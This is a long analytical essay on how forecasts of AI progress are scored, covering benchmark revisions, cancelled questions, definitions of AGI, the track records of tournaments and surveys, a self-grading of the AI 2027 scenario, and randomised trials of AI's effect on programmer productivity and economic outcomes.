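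Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that models scored higher on the corrected set but ranked in broadly the same order. A forecast of which company would lead should therefore score about the same on either version, while a forecast of how high models would score might not.

A judge who keeps the old version scores forecasters on the question they answered, errors included, but someone must keep running new models on that version. Switching to the new version measures mathematical ability more accurately, but it makes scores depend on corrections that forecasters had no way to predict.

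### When the category disappears

For some questions, no version of the measure remains. OpenAI used to rate the danger posed by its models' ability to persuade, and the survey asked whether that rating would rise from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category from its risk framework, so the organisers resolved the question as not applicable and didn't score anyone's forecast on it.

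The organisers could instead have resolved the question as "no". The question on Metaculus was whether OpenAI would report a system with a persuasion score of "High or higher" by the end of the year. OpenAI could not report such a score without a persuasion category, so on a literal reading the answer was no, and a 40% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.16. But a "no" would have suggested that persuasion had stayed below the threshold, which the organisers could not know.

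Cancelling questions when their measure breaks can bias the scores of those that remain. Suppose that, on each of many questions, AI has a 40% chance of passing some threshold and, if it does, a 50% chance of breaking the measure, in which case organisers cancel the question. Of the questions that still resolve, only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, resolve "yes". A forecaster who correctly said 40% can then expect the same Brier score as one who said 10%.

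Time-horizon measures can break when fast progress pushes a model past the longest tasks in the test. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* can be cancelled if the measure becomes ambiguous. If judges cancel such questions mainly when horizons are very long, people who predicted fast progress will lose credit in the cases where they were right.

### Who decides that AGI exists?

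Artificial general intelligence has no agreed measure, so question writers have to supply one. Metaculus asks whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040 and defines this by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology reports a forecast of 96% from more than 1,300 people.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% forecast, but they object that the definition makes the question easy to resolve by removing most of what made it important. They argue that we can't even tell from exam results whether AI will replace workers, so a government learns little about how to prepare from a near-certain forecast that machines will pass exams.

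ARC-AGI-3 is a later example. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize does not claim Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. If a question writer had defined AGI as a score above 95% on this test, AGI would have arrived in September 2026 in one harness but not in the other.

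Another approach is to have people judge the outcome, for example by asking a panel of experts to vote on whether AGI exists. Panelists can consider evidence that no exam covers. But their standards may rise as AI improves, and any who also forecast the result are partly predicting their own votes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament question, number 51, that resolves on whether one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91).

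Bostrom's answer will probably be easy to establish, but the forecasts are hard to interpret. If we ignore the chance that he wrongly says AGI exists, a 9% forecast could mean a 10% chance of AGI and a 90% chance that he acknowledges it if it exists, or 30% for both. Those are very different views of AI, but they would get the same score.

Forecasters can reply that several narrow questions can set limits on a vague one, even if none of them captures its full meaning. If AGI would require achievement A, AGI can't be more probable than A. If achievement B would be enough to establish AGI, AGI is at least as probable as B. Someone who gives A a 50% chance and B a 5% chance by 2035 has put the chance of AGI by then between 5% and 50%. Judges can score the forecasts of A and B.

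The tournament that asked about Bostrom also asked about labour force participation and software's share of US output in 2030. Agreeing on what such figures would show is difficult. Some people might treat a large fall in employment as necessary for AGI, but an economist who expects firms to adopt it slowly would not. A range of 5% to 50% may also be too wide to guide a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and want more of them to cover real work and economic effects, which they admit are harder to define and measure.

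### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to write detailed rules in advance. Manifold's question on METR's doubling time specifies which models to include and how to fit the line. It also rules out systems that cost more than a person would for the same work, or that have a grader pick the best of several attempts. Such rules stop a judge from choosing a method after seeing who would win. But they also commit everyone to a method that may prove to be a poor one, and they can't cover every case. One trader still asked what would happen if the measure became ambiguous.

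Using several measures makes a forecast less dependent on any one of them. The benefit is smaller if the measures share faults, as public tests do when their solutions end up in training data. By the formula for linked questions, four measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Organisers also have to pay to resolve every measure and decide in advance what to do if they disagree.

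The right to re-resolve a question lets organisers fix mistakes. In Epoch's account of the survey, the 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, was first given as 66.3% and later corrected to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Such corrections make the record more accurate, but scores stay provisional and forecasters have to trust whoever makes the changes. On the Manifold question, Eli Lifland makes the final ruling. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, so even a fair ruling that favoured fast progress could look biased.

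When the dispute is about meaning, organisers can report scores under each reading. METR published all three values for Sol, and ARC Prize now lists results from both harnesses. Reporting them all shows whether a forecaster's lead depends on the reading, but sometimes leaves no overall winner. It also lets people quote whichever figure suits them. Organisers can limit that by naming the main reading when they write the question, before anyone knows whom it will favour.

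## How accurate have people been about AI progress?

Many AI forecasts made in the early 2020s have now resolved, most of them while the measures they relied on still worked. One of the largest sets comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, some superforecasters and some subject experts, who had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of those questions had resolved by mid-2025.

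Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these probabilities. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

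| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. Someone who began with even odds on which group had the better probabilities should then be more than 98% confident that the experts did. But this treats the questions as independent, when all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they count as a single observation, the factor is the geometric mean of the four ratios, about 2.8, and the same person should be only 74% confident. For a correlation of 0.5, the formula for linked questions gives a factor of about 5.

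Even the smaller figures can mislead, because the probability of the actual result on a test most naturally means the probability of a score at least that high. Someone whose median forecast was exactly right on all four questions would have given 50% each time. Someone who expected far more progress might have given 90% each time, and would beat the first forecaster by about 10 to 1 in this comparison despite being less accurate. Scoring the groups properly with the CRPS requires their full distributions. Still, all eight published probabilities are below 50%, so both groups' central forecasts were too low. The experts were probably closer, although they may simply have given wider ranges.

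### Why the two groups still tied

Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

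Experts forecast two climate technologies less accurately than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, but their optimism made them more accurate only on AI. The climate experts weren't necessarily the same people as the AI experts, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about treating the AI result as a sign of better judgement.

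Individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. A "no change" forecast would have been badly wrong for MATH or the olympiad. The baselines therefore did well overall because little happened on most of the 38 questions, which is no reason to expect little from AI.

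### Was the crowd near chance?

Metaculus, which combines the forecasts of thousands of users, has an older record on AI. In 2023, a critic claimed that its crowd was near chance on yes-or-no questions about AI, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this score came from a small subset of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the crowd's median scored 0.207, and a version weighted toward forecasters with good records scored 0.182.

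Metaculus compared these scores with 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, which is an easy baseline to beat. If only 30% of such questions resolve "yes", someone who knows only that can score 0.21 by always answering 30%. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd, which scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 therefore doesn't prove that the crowd was poorly calibrated, but good calibration wouldn't show that it knew much.

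On 88 questions about quantities, the crowd did better relative to its baseline, with a CRPS of 0.096 compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. But the question writer sets that range, and including absurd values makes ordinary forecasters look skilled. A forecast of no change or a continued trend would have been a harder baseline to beat. Metaculus also averaged each score over the time the question was open, so the results include forecasts made when the answer was already becoming clear.

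*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines a separate prize contest that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. About 70% of the final forecasts beat an even spread of probability, but the average log score was 0.70, worse than the 2.17 average for all questions about quantities on Metaculus.

Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance. Prieto doubts the conclusion that AI does better on tests than people expect but has less effect on the world,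 partly because some of the measures other than benchmarks had little to do with AI progress. One tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers may depend on conference deadlines.

Prieto also found that when a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The true value fell below the forecaster's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

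### Right about the tests, wrong about the money

By 2025, forecasters who followed AI closely had become much better at predicting test scores. The AI Digest survey, which produced the 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified, had 421 respondents. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

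The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with "no change". A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a human expert's result. Revenue is the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in billions of dollars. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
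|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on everything except public concern. Some of the close results are a little lucky. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other models might have scored higher. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks.

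The large error on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, seems to have had two causes. Some respondents ignored the existing trend because the test looked hard. Others expected companies to withhold high scores that might attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what their systems could do.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is more than $11 billion too low. Anthropic accounts for over half of that gap. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion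 in 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, so a forecast of tripling would have been about right for OpenAI.

This weakens the idea that people who follow AI overestimate its effects. Respondents overestimated public concern, but they greatly underestimated AI revenue, even though, as Epoch points out, they were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else.

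Survey respondents did no better than chance at forecasting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to establish much, but the 30% forecast was low because many respondents concentrated on whether AI could help experts invent new threats, when the rating could also rise if AI gave enough help to people with only basic training.

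Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with so few questions only a very large one could have been. Timelines also depend on more than test scores. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. One important difference between them is how much they think benchmark gains reveal about progress towards AGI, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right about that.

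### What the expert panel has shown so far

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing survey (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the general public monthly questions about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. As of late 2026, the institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel, and many of the questions run to 2030 or 2040. But a few forecasts can already be compared with results.

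The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey that included forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

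A reader's comment on the post adds that the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The previous top four models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Luck may have contributed, because a model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best score is taken from many models' attempts. The forecast was still too low for the question as written, which the institute says will resolve at 33% or more.

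The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, collected between 20 April and 11 May. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the 80% horizon kept growing from there at the slowest of METR's January doubling times, it would be about seven hours by the end of December.

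The median expert also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. At the same slow rate, that would happen early in 2027, so the forecast implies that progress will slow sharply.

Both results make the panel look too cautious, but that may be partly because forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner. If a forecast for the end of 2026 is too low, it fails as soon as a model passes it, while one that is too high can't fail until the year is over. So most errors found before the deadline will be underestimates, even if the panel is unbiased. The institute can avoid this by scoring all the questions with the same deadline together, after it passes.

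### Grading *AI 2027*

In contrast, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, mostly described faster progress than has occurred. The scenario follows a fictional company month by month as AI takes over coding and then AI research, with superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, concludes that quantitative progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

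The 65% is an average of "pace of progress" multipliers, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 that it was half as fast. Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue of about $20 billion exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

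The average depends on how the authors group these results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central. That reason is sound, and grouping by category makes their forecast look worse. But they chose it after seeing the results, and the same data could have produced a headline figure anywhere from 58% to 84%.

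They also had to decide which forecast to grade, because the graph of time horizons they originally shared contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, which is the better comparison for judging what readers saw. It was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the model behind the graph, which is the better comparison for judging the model.

A pace multiplier is not a proper score. The scenario is a single path with no probabilities, so grading it neither rewards forecasters for expressing uncertainty nor penalizes them for hiding it. Lifland's own median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, was 2030, but the scenario had one in March 2027, so the scenario's grade is a poor measure of what he believed. Averaging multipliers can also hide errors. If one prediction was too slow by a factor of two and another was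 too fast by the same factor, both could be badly wrong, yet their average might look respectable.

The 65% pace is easier to interpret when *AI 2027* is compared with simpler forecasts. Suppose the pace is the share of a predicted gain that occurred. If *AI 2027* predicted that a measure would rise by 100 points and it rose by 65, the error was 35 points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 65 points, and a forecast of half the gain by only 15. When growth is exponential, a 65% pace can hide a large error in the level. For example, a quantity predicted to grow eightfold in a year would have grown only about fourfold.

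The hardest item to grade is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. The forecasters found it well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Suppose they had believed uplift was 1.3 and predicted 1.6 a year later, but now think it started at 1.1 and has reached 1.4. Uplift would have risen by the 0.3 they predicted, but measured from their original starting point of 1.3, it would have covered only a third of that increase. Their error about uplift at the time of publication therefore appears in the score as slow progress.

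The current level of uplift is nearly as uncertain. In an August 2026 update from AI Futures Project, one author estimates a twofold speed-up in coding. He treats a factor of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey averaged 4. Since no agreed figure exists, AI Futures Project is judging its own forecast. It publishes its estimates in a spreadsheet and acknowledges clear failures, such as its prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026. It is less strict about its largest quantitative error, which concerned public attention to AI. It suggests that it may have chosen the wrong survey to measure this. That could be true, but a forecaster who was simply wrong might offer the same explanation.

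The August update puts the pace at roughly 70–90% and uses 75% as a working figure. The authors changed their method, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that AI sped up. They dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and began estimating uplift separately for public models and for models still inside the companies. Removing the SWE-bench result would tend to raise the average, while removing old compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, would tend to lower it. The authors concede that "pace" describes the uplift item less naturally now that they have changed their view of past uplift.

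They have a sensible reason for using it anyway, because a detailed scenario can fail in many ways besides being too fast, so it is some evidence for the scenario if events stay roughly on course. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, describes the method in four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then shift the remaining dates to match the observed speed. He and his co-authors treat the result as one source of evidence among several. A leading company would reach an "automated coder" in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. The term means AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

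Kokotajlo is encouraged that three other methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, give similar dates. But Kokotajlo and his coauthors graded *AI 2027* partly on those same three quantities, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent methods would be. They also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

Stretching the dates assumes that the scenario is otherwise right, which the authors don't fully accept. In February, a constant 65% pace put the scenario's rapid takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly. The scenario's later stages also depend on AI accelerating its own development. That effect was small in 2025, so the pace measured that year is weak evidence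 of how strong the effect will become.

By November 2026, AI Futures Project had changed its forecast again, announcing that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, now looked likely in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but argues that many people who revised their forecasts that month should have done so earlier. A pace multiplier for a scenario written in 2025 can't detect such slow updating. Scoring each dated forecast the project has published, weighted by how long it stood, would detect it. Metaculus already scores its crowd in much the same way.

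## How can forecasts of AI's effects on work and the economy be scored?

Some economic forecasts about AI are easy to score. Once AI companies' revenue figures for 2025 came out, anyone could calculate how much some forecasters had underestimated them. But most of the debate about AI and the economy is about AI's effects, which are harder to score because statistics don't show what would have happened without AI.

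Suppose US growth averages 2.5% a year until 2030, and two economists both predicted it. One thinks AI added 0.1 points a year to growth that would otherwise have been 2.4%. The other thinks AI added 1.5 points to growth that would otherwise have been 1.0%, because the population aged and immigration fell. If they were equally confident in the total, every scoring rule gives their growth forecasts the same score. Both effects are plausible. According to AI Frontiers, published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth start at 0.1 points, and Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth.

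AI Frontiers ran into this problem when it put nine forecasts on one chart. Where a forecast gave only AI's contribution to growth, AI Frontiers assumed the economy would grow 2% without AI, a figure neither of the two economists had given. On that assumption, they predict 2.1% and 3.5%, so the forecast of a smaller effect would look more accurate if growth were 2.5%.

Even if both accepted 2% as the best guess for growth without AI, the result would be weak evidence unless that estimate was precise. If the estimate had a standard deviation of one percentage point, an outcome of 2.5% would favour the small effect by only 1.5 to 1. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, the same outcome would favour it by more than 800 to 1. Most of the work in testing a theory of AI's effects therefore goes into estimating what would have happened without AI. Forecasters can at least write down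 that estimate in advance, which stops them from choosing a convenient figure afterwards.

### What economists disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute, in a survey led by Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela, tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and prizes went to the best written explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

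Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of one-day freelance programming jobs. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all five-day ones, and driverless taxis can go wherever people can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so a respondent could forecast slow adoption even in the rapid scenario.

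The table shows the median forecasts, first with everything considered and then assuming rapid progress. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before each date, and participation is the share of adults working or looking for work.

| Group | Growth, 2030 | If rapid | Growth, 2050 | If rapid | Participation, 2050 | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
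| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth, even if machines outperform people at most tasks. The economists' most common reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. But the median economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was wide, from 1% to 7%.

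The unconditional forecasts already include the AI that respondents expect, so they can't serve as a baseline without AI. The slow scenario comes closest. Economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% in that scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The researchers attribute the difference of 4.2 points, or roughly 10 million people, to AI. They warn that worlds with fast and slow progress would differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect. Nobody can check the gap directly, because at most one of the scenarios will happen.

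To find out what the economists disagreed about, the researchers pooled their forecasts and divided the total variance into four parts. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
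| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The 5.2% that Marginal Revolution quoted for disagreement about capabilities is the sum of the last two rows, and nearly all of it reflects individual economists' own uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement between people concerns growth within a scenario. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about the AI but largely agree on the economics.

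A rough calculation explains the result. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7% and 20%. The variance figures imply that rapid progress adds about one percentage point to the growth they expect, so moving from 7% to 20% raises a growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. By contrast, the middle half of their forecasts for growth under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

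That calculation also shows how much the result depends on who answered the survey. For someone who believes that rapid progress would bring growth of 18%, the rate in Korinek and Suh's model, raising the probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% adds about two points to the growth forecast. The pace of progress then matters a great deal, and Cunningham may well be right about debates that include such people. The method also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, because the survey asked for full ranges only under rapid progress. It therefore counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%, enough to move a growth forecast by about a quarter of a point. The researchers acknowledge that vague or broad scenarios may have inflated the share for effects, but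 they think the distortion was limited.

If the finding is even roughly right, scores on capability forecasts can't settle the economic argument. In the pooled forecasts, learning that AI will progress slowly or moderately would reduce the standard deviation of growth in 2030 only from 1.49 points to 1.36. Learning that it will progress rapidly would increase it to 1.98, so even a perfect forecast of AI capability could leave these economists less sure about growth than before.

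### Trials with a control group

Randomised trials give the cleanest estimate of what would have happened without AI. Researchers randomly choose who uses AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results with those obtained without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran such a trial at METR and collected forecasts of the result beforehand (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. The programmers, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists all predicted that AI would save time, but it made the tasks take 19% longer.

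| Forecaster | Predicted change in time | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers in the trial | −24% | 43 |
| Machine-learning specialists | −38% | 57 |
| Economists | −39% | 58 |
| Baseline of no effect | 0% | 19 |

The trial's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% longer, but the baseline of no effect scores better than the programmers' forecast throughout that range. Their forecast would have scored better only if the true time saving had been more than 12%.

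The programmers predicted how long each task would take well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their estimates and the actual times, both with AI and without it. They were wrong only about the difference AI made, and they were still wrong after the trial, when they estimated that it had saved them 20% of their time. If the researchers had scored the forecast of 24% by asking participants, it would have looked almost exact.

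The specialists' payment fell with the square of their error but couldn't go below zero, which, as Becker and colleagues admit, made the scoring rule improper. If a specialist thought AI was equally likely to have no effect or to make programmers three times as fast, their honest average forecast would be twice as fast, which would earn nothing in either case. Forecasting either extreme would earn $25 on average. The flaw matters only for specialists who think errors that large are possible.

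The result applies to skilled people working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues expected better tools to change it. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more), so both ranges include zero.

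METR considers even these figures unreliable because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred others from joining.

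Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other four. If programmers keep those four out of the trial, it finds a saving of 5%, although the average over all ten is 23%. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it also thinks the problem affects a minority of people and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the overall saving at about 6%, with estimates between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and people included.

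Researchers could avoid this by asking people what AI does for them, but the answers are hard to trust. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

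AI can speed up work by more than it raises the value of that work, because people may use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up and one hour using AI to build a chart tool that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 27 hours without AI instead of eight, a speed-up of 3.4. But the researcher would never have built the tool without AI, and if it is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, the day's value has risen by about 13%. Epoch AI makes the same point about code that would not have been worth writing without AI. For this reason, METR (2026) treats its estimates for seven of its own staff, whose time savings on AI-assisted tasks ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

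### Scoring many effects at once

A single trial resolves only one forecasting question, but the main sample in Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She then compared their predictions with results that came out after the models' training data ended.

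For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, only the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026 were safe to use. Its mean squared error was 0.021, measured in squared standard deviations of each outcome. Predicting no effect every time gave 0.040, and predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave 0.035. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%, while GPT-5.1's contained 65%.

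Part of each forecast's measured error comes from chance in the trial, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would miss the reported one. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the square of the trial's standard error from the squared forecast error. On the questions where she could make this correction, Astra's error fell from 0.024 to 0.015, so nearly 40% of its apparent inaccuracy was noise in the trials. Noise is likely to inflate errors similarly whenever forecasts of effects are scored against single studies. The correction doesn't change the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question, because it subtracts the same amount from both.

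These results are better than the METR forecasts would suggest, but they come from a favourable selection. Vivalt's models proposed 14,103 questions, and about one in ten met the requirement of a matching, measurable result. The sample favours studies with detailed plans, and studies with longer plans were easier to forecast. Vivalt can't rule out that some results had leaked into the training data, though removing the most accurately predicted papers didn't change the conclusion. She compared the forecasts only with simple baselines, not with human forecasts of the same effects. It is also unknown whether skill at predicting trials carries over to effects that no trial can measure.

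### From a trial to the whole economy

Acemoglu forecasts that firms will automate about 5% of all work. If they saved 18% on that work, the estimate for METR's returning programmers, the economy would gain 0.9%. The ends of that estimate's range give results from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of almost 0.5%. So even if programmers were typical of all workers, the trial would be compatible with Acemoglu's forecast, with more than twice his forecast, and with AI harming the economy.

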